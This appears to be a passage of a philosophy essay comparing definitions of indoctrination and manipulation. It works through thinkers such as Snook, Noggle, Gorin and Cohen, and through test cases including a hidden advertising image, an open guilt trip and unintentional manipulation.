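Philosophers of education have had a version of this argument about indoctrination and teaching since the 1960s. "Indoctrination" was once a synonym for "instruction". In *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation*, a thesis on faith schools, Wareham (2017) reports Richard Gatchel's view that the First World War made Americans more conscious of the difference between democratic and absolutist methods, and that educators gradually came to see indoctrination as the opposite of education for democracy.

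People now often accuse schools of indoctrination for partisan reasons. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), most philosophers in these debates have looked for criteria to tell which accusations are well founded. A reference entry, *The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination*, credits the philosopher Ivan Snook with classifying the criteria. The usual candidates are the teacher's method and intention, the lesson's content, and the outcome for the pupil.

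Teachers drill children in their times tables, and few people call that indoctrination. Yet it would be indoctrination if the word meant getting pupils to accept things without considering reasons, as someone who defines it by method might say. David Cooper suggested that drilling counts as indoctrination only when a rational method is available. Wareham reports that the philosophers Callan and Arena replied that one is available for times tables too, since a teacher could derive every product by reasoning, though it would be tedious. Snook imagined a head teacher who hears that the children in room 47 are reciting. He may start to worry if they are chanting "The Prime Minister is a scoundrel", but not if they are chanting the spelling of "enough".

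The head teacher's reaction suggests that content matters. Antony Flew summed up this view as "no doctrines, no indoctrination". Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, describes John Wilson's version, in which indoctrinators teach uncertain beliefs as if they were certain. Wilson counts a belief as uncertain if a sane and sensible person could know the relevant facts and arguments and still not hold it. R. M. Hare asked who counts as sane and sensible. If almost everyone does, then nearly every moral or political belief is uncertain, because some sane and sensible person will reject it, and teaching it as certain would be indoctrination.

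Some doctrines also seem fine to teach. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) points out that a lesson on why democracy is just promotes an ideology, yet most people distinguish ordinary civic education from indoctrination. Wareham compares two lessons on the same doctrine, the five pillars of Islam, one in a non-denominational school and the other in a madrassa. The first teacher wants her pupils to know what Muslims believe, while the second wants them to believe it. This suggests that intention matters more than content.

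### Snook's definition and its critics

Hare thought teachers educate when they aim to help pupils think for themselves, and indoctrinate when they aim to stop them from doing so. John White was more exact about the aim, saying that the indoctrinator wants the child to believe something "in such a way that nothing will shake this belief".

Callan and Arena objected with the example of a teacher who proves to her class that 2 is the only even prime number. Her pupils will never give up that belief, and she may well have wanted that, but she isn't indoctrinating them. Snook's 1972 definition avoids this problem. He holds that a person indoctrinates if he teaches intending his pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". The mathematics teacher doesn't intend this, because she wants the belief to rest on the proof.

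Her lesson also raises a difficulty for Arrington's contrast between guaranteeing a result and influencing it. Any pupil who understands "even" and "prime" and follows the proof will accept the conclusion, and the teacher knows this. Proof is one of the most reliable methods of persuasion, even though it is very unlike brainwashing.

Another case seems to support an intention-based definition. Notes from the University of Florida (2023) describe a teacher who explains that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and takes plenty of time over questions and rival hypotheses. One pupil accepts the theory dogmatically, just because he thinks it's a cool idea. The teacher doesn't seem to have indoctrinated him, perhaps because she never intended him to believe it dogmatically. Intention also helps to distinguish indoctrination from bad teaching. A lazy history teacher who makes her class memorise the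 textbook may unintentionally leave them with beliefs they can't defend.

The main difficulty for Snook is the sincere believer. A teacher in Nazi Germany who believed the party's ideology probably didn't want his pupils to believe it regardless of the evidence. He thought the evidence supported it and that any apparent evidence against it was worthless. White considered a similar case, in which Marxist or Roman Catholic teachers welcome discussion because they are sure it could never undermine their doctrines. He answered that teachers may not really intend what they say they intend. If they really wanted a child to believe only on good grounds, they would explore whether there were any, and then they wouldn't be indoctrinating.

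Wareham thinks this underestimates how badly a sincere person can fail. A teacher who was herself indoctrinated may try to present the alternatives fairly but do it so poorly that her pupils can't evaluate those alternatives. White could insist that she doesn't really intend her pupils to think for themselves, but then he seems to be judging her intention by its results.

Gregory and Woods raised the case of a teacher with no religious views who passes on Christian doctrine only to keep his job and doesn't care whether anyone believes it. They suggested that the institution gives his work a purpose he needn't share. This may be right for a school with an explicit mission, but Wareham points out that it can be hard to say who in an institution must have the intention, and a school's leaders may be as sincere as its teachers.

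Casement attacks the intention criterion with three classroom cases. In the first, a teacher playing devil's advocate pretends to believe that killers should be killed. He wants his students to argue, but some accept the view on his authority. In the second, a teacher presents three positions on stealing and tries to be neutral. The students can tell which one he favours, and some adopt it because they are in awe of him. In the third, a lesson on the morality of slavery leaves students convinced that southern whites are bigots, which the teacher never meant to convey. Casement counts all three as indoctrination because in each case the teacher's contribution leads students to accept a doubtful belief uncritically.

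White had already objected to definitions like this. If I indoctrinate someone whenever they pick up a false belief from something I did on purpose, I may be indoctrinating people whenever I act. Casement replies that we need some word for cases where the pupil ends up in the same state as a victim of deliberate indoctrination, and that we might as well recognise both intentional and unintentional indoctrination.

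That is reasonable for the students who copied their teacher's view of stealing, but less so for Fred. Casement's definition covers only false or questionable beliefs, so he could exclude Fred by saying that the asteroid theory is well established. But suppose the teacher had taught a more speculative theory just as carefully, and Fred had found it cool. By Casement's definition, she would then have indoctrinated him, even though she did nothing worse than in the original case.

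Wareham also defines indoctrination by its outcome, but she requires that teaching directly cause that outcome. The pupil ends up closed-minded, with a barrier between a belief and the reasons for or against it. The barrier needn't be permanent. Natacha Tormey left the Children of God, the cult she grew up in, at eighteen, and she still describes what happened to her there as indoctrination. The word "directly" might exclude Fred, whose dogmatism came from his own taste for exciting ideas, though it is hard to say how large a part a pupil's temperament must play before the result counts as indirect.

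By 1989 Snook thought philosophers were as clear about indoctrination as they could ever be. *How to Make Our Ideas of Indoctrination Clear* (Bredo, 2009) quotes this remark and suggests asking what purposes each definition serves well or badly, instead of looking for the essence of indoctrination. This helps here because a head who is deciding whether to discipline a teacher has good reason to ask what the teacher intended, while a parent who wants to know whether her son can still think about religion for himself needs to know how the teaching affected him.

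Arrington's account requires an outcome as well as an intention, because C controls P only if P does A. But he considers only whether the act or belief occurs, while Casement and Wareham care about how the pupil holds the belief. Arrington's conditions don't distinguish between two students who both believe that the moon's phases depend on sunlight, one because she has seen why and the other because her teacher would punish her for doubting it.

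### Would an aim to allow questions repair the account?

Arrington could borrow from Hare and add that C doesn't control P if C intends P to be able to question what she learns. He could then adopt the remaining-conditions reading without implying that Grace controls her students, since she wants them to ask awkward questions about the ball. Joan wouldn't count as a controller either, because being able to read is one of the best ways to check what people tell you. The drinks company would still count as controlling Nina.

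But this addition doesn't help the woman at dinner who asks for the salt. She has no aims concerning the man's capacity for critical thought, so on the remaining-conditions reading she still controls him. Arrington could exclude her by requiring instead that a controller positively wants P not to question the influence. But this would also exclude a drinks company that doesn't care either way, and so would requiring the controller to hide the influence. Snook's definition excludes the company too. The company hasn't thought about evidence, so it doesn't intend Nina to want lemonade regardless of the evidence.

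White's description of a good teacher suggests a better repair. This teacher wants a child to believe something if and only if the child has come to see good grounds for it. So one necessary condition of the belief is that the child finds the grounds convincing, and the teacher leaves that to the child. Grace leaves it to her students, even if she is certain how they will respond. The company leaves no such judgment to Nina, because the image works without her assessing anything. With this addition, the remaining-conditions reading implies that the company controls Nina but Grace doesn't control her students.

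This gets both cases right, but it gives up Arrington's idea that a controller is someone who guarantees the result. Grace may be more certain of how her students will respond than the company is of how Nina will. The important difference is whether the influence works through P's own assessment, which has little to do with how many conditions C means to supply. Like a requirement of secrecy, the repair would also exclude the robber, so it could define only manipulation.

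The repair fails when a teacher sincerely believes what she teaches, if it depends only on her intentions. Suppose a teacher grew up believing that the earth is six thousand years old. She invites questions and answers each one with what she believes is good evidence. Her pupils never hear how geologists date rocks, and they learn to dismiss anyone who disagrees. She wants them to believe only on good grounds, so she intends to leave the matter to them. But they are hardly better able to question the belief than Nina is to question her wish for lemonade.

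### Simplified lessons

Teachers also tell their pupils things they know aren't quite true. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who says that a teacher may need to mention a difficult theorem to illustrate an easier subject that comes first, and must then settle for "a general though somewhat inaccurate notion" of the theorem. Maimonides adds that it may be convenient to treat a metaphysical problem as solved one way on one occasion and the opposite way on another.

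Cohen uses the passage against Moti Gorin, whose definition of manipulation includes deliberately influencing people towards something they lack sufficient reason for. Cohen thinks we won't tend to call the inaccuracy manipulative if we look at the learning process as a whole and learners can't reach the best understanding without it.

This is plausible for a chemistry teacher who tells thirteen-year-olds that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. She knows this is wrong and that her pupils can't yet follow the physics that shows why. On the remaining-conditions reading, she controls what they believe. The repair based on White doesn't clearly help her, because she knows there are no good grounds for the picture and so isn't leaving the children to find them.

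It seems more relevant that she would like her pupils to replace the picture later, and would admit that it is only a model if one of them asked. This seems to matter more than whether anyone ever corrects their belief. Many of them will drop chemistry at sixteen and believe in tiny planets for the rest of their lives, and it would be odd to say that she manipulated them but not their classmates who went on to study physics.

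Some simplifications, however, do harm by making later learning harder. A history teacher might leave the massacres out of his country's past because he thinks children need a simple story first, and expect them to learn the rest when they are older. But his pupils grow so attached to the flattering version that they later dismiss the accurate one as propaganda. Teaching the planetary atom, by contrast, usually makes the next chemistry lesson easier. Both teachers intended a temporary simplification, so the difference lies in how the lessons affected the pupils.

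### Children too young to weigh reasons

A two-year-old can't assess the case against hitting her sister, but parents still teach her not to. Hare denied that this is normally indoctrination. As Casement explains, Hare thought that adults who teach morals to small children usually intend the children to think critically about those morals when they are old enough.

Harvey Siegel gives a similar defence, which Wareham discusses. Siegel thinks it is acceptable to give a child beliefs without reasons if this is temporary and the adult means to teach her, as early as possible, to ask for reasons. He calls this "non-indoctrinative belief-inculcation". Thomas Green kept the word "indoctrination" and said it can be both good and necessary. Others have argued, following Wittgenstein, that indoctrination is inevitable, since a child must take in a whole picture of the world before she can question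 any part of it. Much of this disagreement is about what to call the practice, because neither side wants parents to wait until a child can follow an argument before passing on beliefs.

But a general aim of raising a critical thinker doesn't settle whether a particular act is manipulative. Cohen describes a parent whose daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas. The parent tells her that if she can dress faster than he does, this will show she is now "truly a grown up". Cohen lists this among the manipulations of an ordinary morning. The parent may want her to learn to think for herself, but he still overcomes her refusal with a challenge that has nothing to do with why she should get dressed.

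A brainwasher could share Hare's aim. Suppose a captor plans to release his prisoner in five years and pay for him to study philosophy, and sincerely hopes that he will then examine the belief he acquired in his cell. The captor has still brainwashed the prisoner. The prisoner could weigh reasons well until the captor stopped him from sleeping, while the two-year-old did not yet have that ability, so her parents did not override it. Hare's defence therefore works for the parents but not for the captor, though both intend the same thing for the future.

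## Do other definitions based on the manipulator's aims fare better?

Hare and Snook defined indoctrination by what a teacher wants to happen to her pupils' judgment. Several later definitions of manipulation similarly depend on what C wants to happen to P's thinking in the process of getting P to act. Arrington's earlier definition also depends on C's aims, but only on what C wants P to do and how many of the act's necessary conditions C means to secure.

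Two cases are a good test for Arrington's successors, because his third condition could not correctly classify both. In one, a drinks company shows thirsty Nina a hidden image of its lemonade. In the other, Grace explains the phases of the moon with a ball and a lamp.

### Noggle's three levers

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from varied examples. A swindler poses as a police officer to get a woman's savings. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. In a story that may not be true, B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

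Noggle thinks that manipulators try to lead people astray. He pictures a machine with three levers, which are belief, desire and emotion, and each lever has an ideal setting:

- People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant to the matter at hand.
- Their desires should match their own beliefs about what they have most reason to do.
- Their emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

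To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Iago moves Othello's beliefs when he hints that Desdemona is unfaithful, and his emotions when he provokes his jealousy. Sulking is a subtler example. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn, but Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. He wants her to feel sympathy and so give his preference more weight than it deserves on her night. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, because she already knows what he likes.

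The same kind of influence is innocent when you use it to correct what you see as a mistake. If you describe starving children in vivid detail to someone who you think gives their suffering too little weight, you play on his emotions but don't manipulate him. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

### Whose standards count?

People disagree about which facts are relevant and how angry or guilty someone ought to feel, so Noggle has to specify whose standards count, and he chooses the influencer's. On his view, an influencer C acts manipulatively if C tries to make another person, P, fall short of what C takes to be ideal for P.

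Noggle argues for this by comparing manipulation with lying. If I tell you something I believe to be false, I have lied even if it turns out to be true. A man who preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying if he believes it. Noggle adds that a rule against manipulation is of little use if people can't tell when they are breaking it. An influencer may be wrong about what is true or relevant, but she knows her own view of it.

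The drawback of this definition is that it implies sincere people can't manipulate anyone in this way. A racist who stirs up fears that he thinks are well founded wouldn't be acting manipulatively. Noggle accepts this, and says the sincere racist may be doing something worse than one who only pretends.

Grace passes the test easily, because she is trying to give her students a true belief about the moon. So does Joan, the teacher who will do almost anything to get her five-year-olds reading. Her determination made her a controller on two readings of Arrington's third condition, but Noggle's test depends on the direction in which she is trying to influence her pupils, not on how hard she tries. This seems to me the biggest improvement on Arrington.

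The chemistry teacher who describes electrons as tiny planets is a harder case, since she teaches something she knows to be wrong. But Noggle specifies in a note that a manipulator tries to make people fall *further* short of the ideal than they already do, and a child who knew nothing about atoms has arguably moved closer to the truth. Noggle's definition also implies that a teacher who sincerely believes the earth is six thousand years old isn't manipulating her pupils. That is reasonable, even if she has left them unable to assess the evidence.

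Under Noggle's definition, whether Nina is manipulated depends on what the company's marketing director believes. Suppose he knows that sugary drinks leave people thirstier. He is then manipulating Nina, because he wants her to expect more relief from lemonade than he thinks it will give her. But if he sincerely believes that nothing is better for a thirsty person, he is only counselling her. Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle, who replied that a sincere advertiser doesn't act manipulatively, though Noggle seems to doubt that there are any.

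This is hard to accept, because Nina can't examine the link even when the director is sincere. Noggle could say that the sincere director wrongs her in some other way. But his definition also doesn't distinguish between the hidden image and the poster. Under his definition, the cynical director manipulates Nina whichever one he uses, while the sincere director doesn't manipulate her in either case. Crisp might agree about the cynical director, since he objects to after-shave advertisements that everyone can see, but he would hardly agree about the sincere one.

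### Do manipulators aim at bad reasoning?

Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises the more basic objection that definitions of this kind treat a side effect of manipulation as its aim.

The drinks company wants Nina's money, and it would be just as pleased if she bought the lemonade after carefully comparing every drink at the kiosk. Noggle could answer that people intend their means as well as their ends, and that the faulty link is the company's means. That answer works for the cynical director, who knows that the link is faulty. But many people who sell things have probably never asked themselves whether their customers' desires match their reasons.

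Arrington's first condition is more realistic because a company that has never thought about the quality of Nina's reasoning may still intend her to buy a drink. A definition that requires an intention about the target's reasoning can avoid counting Grace and Joan as manipulators, but it may also fail to count a thoughtless advertiser as one. Klenk's solution is to define manipulation by what the influencer neglects.

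Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. She imagines a president who has doubts about harsh security policies, including torture. An adviser tells him that looking tough will help him get re-elected, and he approves them. He has fallen short of various ideals, and the adviser intended the result, but Barnhill doesn't think the adviser manipulated him. It would be different if a colleague who knew he was insecure about making tough decisions had flattered him as the kind of man who makes them.

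She therefore proposes that a manipulator makes people fall short in ways that typically aren't in their own interest. This separates her two biscuit cases. You are manipulating buyers if you bake biscuits before showing them round your house so that the smell makes them keener on it, but not if you work in a bakery and put a fresh batch in the window. Passers-by can learn something from the smell about what the bakery sells, whereas buyers learn nothing from it about the house.

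### Giving in to pressure

Some of Irving's tactics against Tonya, such as nagging, don't look like tricks. She may know exactly what he is doing and give in because she is tired of it. In later work that Cohen discusses, Noggle tries to explain such pressure and trickery in the same way. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against her own better judgment, a failing that philosophers call akrasia. Tonya still thinks her original plan was better, but Irving has got her to make the mistake of letting the prospect of another hour of nagging affect her more than it should.

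But people sometimes give in to manipulative pressure without making a mistake. Cohen uses Barnhill's example of a couple discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. The parent who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them, but his partner has still manipulated him.

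Cohen's example of a beggar is similar. The beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set his children an example. He gives in accordance with his own values, as the beggar planned.

A possible reply draws on Noggle's 1996 paper, which distinguishes influencing a person from changing her circumstances. He compares this to the difference between riding a horse and herding cattle. On that view, the parent with the camping trip has manoeuvred his partner without manipulating her. Barnhill also sets the case aside as manipulation of a situation. But most people would readily call both cases manipulation, and Cohen says that Noggle has since extended his account to some changes in people's surroundings, such as where food is placed in a cafeteria.

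### James and his cousin's inheritance

Noggle's definition requires only an attempt to lead someone astray. A more common view, which Cohen traces to Lawrence Stern in 1974, is that manipulators bypass or subvert their targets' reason. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators needn't do either.

Few manipulators bypass reason completely. Gorin imagines a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious votes. The politician relies on the voters' ability to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

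Subverting reason is more common. One of Gorin's doctors doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a woman of ninety. He knows that 90% of patients survive it, but he tells her, truthfully, that 10% don't. She decides it is too risky. He has exploited a bias, without upsetting or confusing her, to get a decision that doesn't fit her own values.

Gorin then describes a case in which nothing goes wrong with the target's reasoning. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would have no meaning if there were no God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. But he believes in God, so he is content to live. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks them over calmly, is convinced, and kills himself.

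James doesn't lie, exploit any bias or hurry Jacques. Jacques's decision follows from what he already believes. Yet it seems clear that James manipulates him.

Gorin considers the reply that Jacques did reason badly, because he was wrong to think that a life without God isn't worth living. James didn't give him that belief, but he used it. This reply requires a broader idea of what reason is for, on which good reasoning should lead people to what they really have reason to do, not only to what fits their existing beliefs. But then whether James manipulated Jacques depends on the truth about the meaning of life, which seems irrelevant to the charge against him.

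On Noggle's definition, whether James manipulates Jacques depends on what James believes. If James believes people can live well without God, he is leading Jacques towards a decision based on a belief James thinks is false, much as Iago did with Othello. If James agrees with Jacques that such a life is worthless, but wants to go on living anyway, Noggle seems to have no grounds for calling him a manipulator.

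A philosophy lecturer could give Jacques the same arguments as James does, with no idea what Jacques will do. Jacques could reason in exactly the same way and die for the same reasons, but nobody would say that the lecturer manipulated him. The two speakers differ only in their aims, which is strong evidence for defining manipulation by aims. The comparison also counts against the repair based on John White's good teacher, who leaves the pupil to judge whether the grounds are convincing, because James leaves that to Jacques too.

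Arrington's definition handles this case surprisingly well. The lecturer fails its first condition because he doesn't intend the suicide. James does intend it and supplies the only thing that was missing, so on the remaining-conditions reading James controls Jacques and the lecturer doesn't.

### Gorin's four conditions

Gorin's own view is that manipulators deliberately influence people in ways that fail to track reasons. In a later version of the definition, which Cohen quotes, C manipulates P when C deliberately and without coercion influences P to do A, and one of the following is also true:

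1. C believes that P doesn't have sufficient reason to do A.
2. C believes that P has sufficient reason to do A, but this isn't what motivates C.
3. P's sufficient reason does motivate C, but C deliberately gets P to do A for some other reason.
4. C uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons.

James is a manipulator whatever he thinks about the meaning of life. Either he believes that Jacques has no good reason to die, or he believes that Jacques has one but he himself is interested only in the money.

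The definition also handles the case of the sincere marketing director better than Noggle's does. However much the director believes in his lemonade, a hidden image of a bottle beside a swimmer could just as easily make people want seawater. The image's influence doesn't track reasons, so he is manipulating Nina.

The picture on the poster and many ordinary kindnesses don't reliably track reasons either. Cohen's example is a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a hard time. You mean to encourage her, and the pat gives her no reason for anything, but it would be absurd to call you a manipulator.

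Gorin's definition doesn't count Grace as a manipulator, because she wants her students to accept the explanation for the reasons that support it. But suppose she falls ill and her substitute cares only about the fee. He gives the same demonstration with the ball and lamp. He knows that the explanation is correct and that the students have every reason to believe it, but this isn't why he teaches it. By Gorin's definition, he is manipulating them. Cohen argues more generally that if people always act from self-interest, as some thinkers have believed, nearly all good advice would count as manipulative.

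Gorin could reply that the substitute would stop if he found the explanation was wrong, so the students' reasons do matter to him. That may be true of most teachers who work for the money. But even a teacher who would have taught nonsense just as happily isn't obviously manipulating anybody when he gives a clear and accurate lesson.

Cohen also argues that Gorin's definition doesn't tell us when an ulterior motive matters. Suppose David tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet some useful people at a party, but his motive is the hope that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this would be honest advice if Dina had asked him whether to go, but manipulation if David had approached her, knowing that she was attracted to him. Gorin's conditions don't mention who started the conversation, so we have to know already that this matters.

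Two of Cohen's other counterexamples are less convincing. In one, two people on a bad date realise they aren't suited. They fill the time by explaining abstract ideas to each other, without taking much care over the arguments, and each goes home with a couple of beliefs based on bad reasons. Cohen says this fits Gorin's first condition, although neither person manipulated the other. But the definition covers only deliberate influence, and they were trying to avoid an awkward silence, not to change each other's minds.

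In the other, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves. The advice is excellent, he gives it for that reason, and he plans to follow it himself. But he knows that Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and speaks without enthusiasm to stop her guessing his plans. Cohen thinks that Michael is acting manipulatively. He thinks Gorin's definition misses this because Michael has no ulterior motive and guides Rachel by the same reason that motivates him.

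A defender of Gorin might say that an unenthusiastic voice is a means of influence that doesn't track reasons. Or he might deny that Michael is manipulating Rachel, since Michael only stops a bad habit from interfering with her judgment. Cohen says elsewhere in the chapter that he doesn't expect readers to agree about every example.

### Hidden influence and the open guilt trip

The lemonade image seems worse than the poster because Nina can't see it. Some philosophers define manipulation by whether the influence is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential 2019 definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

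This gives the right answer about Nina, Grace and the poster. It also improves on the fourth condition Arrington might have added, that C intends P not to notice the influence, because it depends on what P is able to notice and not only on what C wants. A company that made its image brief only to avoid spoiling the film wouldn't meet that fourth condition, but it would still influence Nina in a way she couldn't easily become aware of.

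Some honest teachers are less open than Grace. Joan wants to get a five-year-old boy reading, so she gives him books about diggers, the only thing he cares about. He thinks he is finding out about diggers, and at his age he couldn't easily work out her aim. If that makes her influence hidden, she counts as manipulating him, which seems harsh.

The main objection to the hidden-influence view, which Klenk makes, is that a lot of manipulation is open. The guilt trip is the obvious example. In Barnhill's version, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money, and all weekend he tells her that she is going to a dangerous country and that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip can work even if Janice knows at the time exactly what her father is doing and how.

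Radim Bělohrad has suggested that manipulators at least hide their intentions. But Mike needn't hide his, since Janice can know that he wants her to stay at home. Cohen gives another example, seduction, which can succeed even when the target sees the intention behind it.

Barnhill compares Mike with a father whose daughter has embezzled money from her employer. This father tells her all weekend that what she did was wrong and that she should give the money back. Like Janice, she feels guilty and does what her father wants, but he isn't manipulating her. Both fathers are equally open, so the hidden-influence definition can't distinguish the two cases. Noggle's definition can, because guilt is a more fitting response to stealing than to taking a holiday, provided that Mike thinks so himself. Gorin's can too, because Mike's own reason is that Janice should save money, but he gets her to act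 on her guilt about her parents' fear.

| Case | Noggle | Gorin | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden image, cynical director | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden image, sincere director | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Grace's lesson | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| James's arguments | Depends on what James believes | Manipulation | Not manipulation, unless a hidden motive is enough |
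| Open guilt trip | Manipulation, if Mike thinks the guilt excessive | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

Under all three definitions, the cynical director is a manipulator and Grace is not. No reading of Arrington's third condition could give both results. Gorin's definition has the best results in the table, but it does badly with the pat on the shoulder and the substitute teacher.

### Cohen's alternative to a definition

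Cohen suspects that nobody will find a definition that works. He says that some philosophers look at the process of influence and others at its outcome, and that neither settles whether the influence is manipulative. A man might give a valid proof, expecting his listener to get lost and be too embarrassed to admit it. He is manipulating the listener even though the process is flawless. A father might make his daughter feel guilty about something she ought to feel guilty about, but rub it in manipulatively, so that the outcome is appropriate but the process isn't. Cohen concludes that we need a practical sense of what manipulation is before we can tell which test to use.

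In a later chapter, Cohen proposes that manipulation is a cluster concept. This means that there is a list of typical features, none of which every case must have, and the more of them a case has, the closer it is to a typical one. He lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
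- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- a low baseline expectation of influence

He thinks we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and that this is how we tell which combinations are enough. Felicia Ackerman had made a similar suggestion with a longer list. Barnhill finds this kind of view tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when people raise seventeen counterexamples to her own account.

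The list handles many of the difficult cases well. James leaves Jacques's rational control intact, but he acts for his own sake, exploits a vulnerability and uses his cousin as a pawn in a plan. Janice's father hides nothing, but he knows how to influence her. The pat on the shoulder has hardly any of the listed features.

It is less useful when people disagree. Two people can agree about every item on the list while one thinks the sincere marketing director is only sharing his enthusiasm and the other thinks he is manipulating Nina. Cohen can only tell them to look again. Noggle and Gorin also reach different answers, but they at least give reasons. Noggle's is based on what the director believes, and Gorin's on how the image works.

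Cohen also says that a definition can survive some counterexamples, since ordinary social concepts are vague. If so, Noggle could admit that his definition fails in some borderline cases and still claim that it explains the central ones.

Arrington's third condition may even belong on the list. If the intensity of an intention means how determined someone is to get a result, then a controller who will supply whatever turns out to be missing has a very intense intention. That would count towards manipulation without being enough for it. Joan is as determined as anyone, but little else on the list would count towards calling her a manipulator.

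## Can someone manipulate without intending to?

Ellen is thinking of spending Christmas with her husband's family. Whenever she mentions it, her widowed father, Frank, says he doesn't mind and will be perfectly happy with a tin of soup. She feels guilty and stays with him. If someone accused Frank of manipulating her, he would be hurt, because he believes he was telling her not to worry.

Noggle and Gorin both define manipulation partly by what the manipulator is trying to do, so their definitions have trouble with a man who doesn't think he is trying to do anything. Yet many people would say that Frank manipulated his daughter. Someone who says that manipulation needn't be intentional could mean any of four things:

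1. A manipulator need not intend the target to do anything in particular.
2. A manipulator need not intend to impair the target's reasoning.
3. A manipulator need not know that the influence is manipulative.
4. A manipulator need not have any intentions at all.

In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) distinguish two requirements about intention. The specific requirement is that manipulators have an intention with a certain content, while the general one is only that they can form intentions and act intentionally. You can reject every specific requirement and still think that only someone with intentions can manipulate.

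We can easily accept that a manipulator need not intend the target to act. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who follows some radicals on Twitter. She knows that they want to provoke an emotional reaction, but she still comes away angrier at the media and the left. The radicals may only want her to feel angry, not to do anything about it. Arrington could allow for this by letting A stand for a feeling as well as an act.

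It is also plausible that someone can manipulate people without intending to impair their reasoning. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad, but he has no wish for them to choose it for bad reasons. Klenk thinks a manager who did have that wish would seem no more manipulative. If so, the intention to impair people's reasoning isn't what makes the arrangement manipulative.

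### Baron's strange apology

Marcia Baron discussed the manipulator's state of mind in a 2014 paper on the *mens rea* of manipulation. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the legal term for the mental element of a crime, such as the intent to kill in a murder.

Baron imagines someone apologising for manipulating a friend by saying that he didn't mean to, didn't realise he was doing it, and would never have done it had he known. This sounds odd, though the same words would be a good apology for standing on the friend's foot. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Baron thinks the apology is odd because it implies that manipulation can be unintentional.

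But the man's apology makes more sense if he meant to get his way and only later saw that his methods were manipulative. People do say things like "I can see now that I was manipulating you". If he didn't mean to influence his friend at all, it is hard to see why he is confessing to manipulation.

Baron's own description of the manipulator allows for this. She says manipulators combine the aim of getting someone to do what they want with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". In law, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, such as when they drive with brakes they know are failing. They are negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, such as when they drive without ever thinking to have their failing brakes checked.

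Irving fits Baron's description when he sulks to change Tonya's plans. He knows that his sulking may wear her down without convincing her, and he does it anyway. He doesn't want her to decide badly, and he would have used a good argument if he had thought of one. So he intends her to change her plans but is only reckless about how she comes to do it.

Frank is a harder case, because he isn't aware of any risk that talking about soup will make Ellen feel guilty. By the legal standard, he is negligent at most.

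### Motives that people hide from themselves

Kate Manne goes further than Baron in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*. Jongepier and Klenk say she requires very little intention for manipulation and argues that people can manipulate unwittingly.

It is plausible that Frank does intend Ellen to stay, even though he would honestly deny it. He mentions the soup only when she talks about going away, and he cheers up as soon as she agrees to stay. If mentioning the soup didn't persuade her, he would probably remark on how quiet the house gets in the evenings. Someone pursuing a goal would adjust his behaviour in this way.

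On this view, Frank's manipulation is intentional, but he doesn't know about it. The essay *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* holds that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person.

The essay's main example is the heroine of the French film *Amélie*, a shy young woman who decides to secretly make other people happy. She arranges an unlikely love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died in an accident. Amélie means well and gains little from it. She seems to be sorting out other people's lives to avoid her own romantic problems, so she may not fully understand her motives.

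The essay calls Amélie's behaviour creepy, and suggests that manipulators treat other people as playthings. A person can do that while thinking of herself as kind. The essay also argues that a love affair is good for someone only if they are willing to have it and willing for it to come about the way it does. So the people Amélie manipulated would have had a fair complaint against her if they had found out, even if they enjoyed the results.

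Amélie's case supports the claim that people can manipulate others without knowing they are doing so. But she plans her schemes very carefully, so her case doesn't support the further claim that manipulators need no intentions.

Hidden motives are easy to allege and hard to disprove. If Ellen's brother accuses Frank of manipulating her, and then treats Frank's denial as a sign of how deeply he has hidden his motive from himself, Frank cannot defend himself. It would be fairer to look at when Frank talks about soup. If he does so just as much after Ellen has agreed to stay, he probably does it because he likes soup, rather than from a hidden wish to keep her there.

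### Klenk's indifferent manipulator

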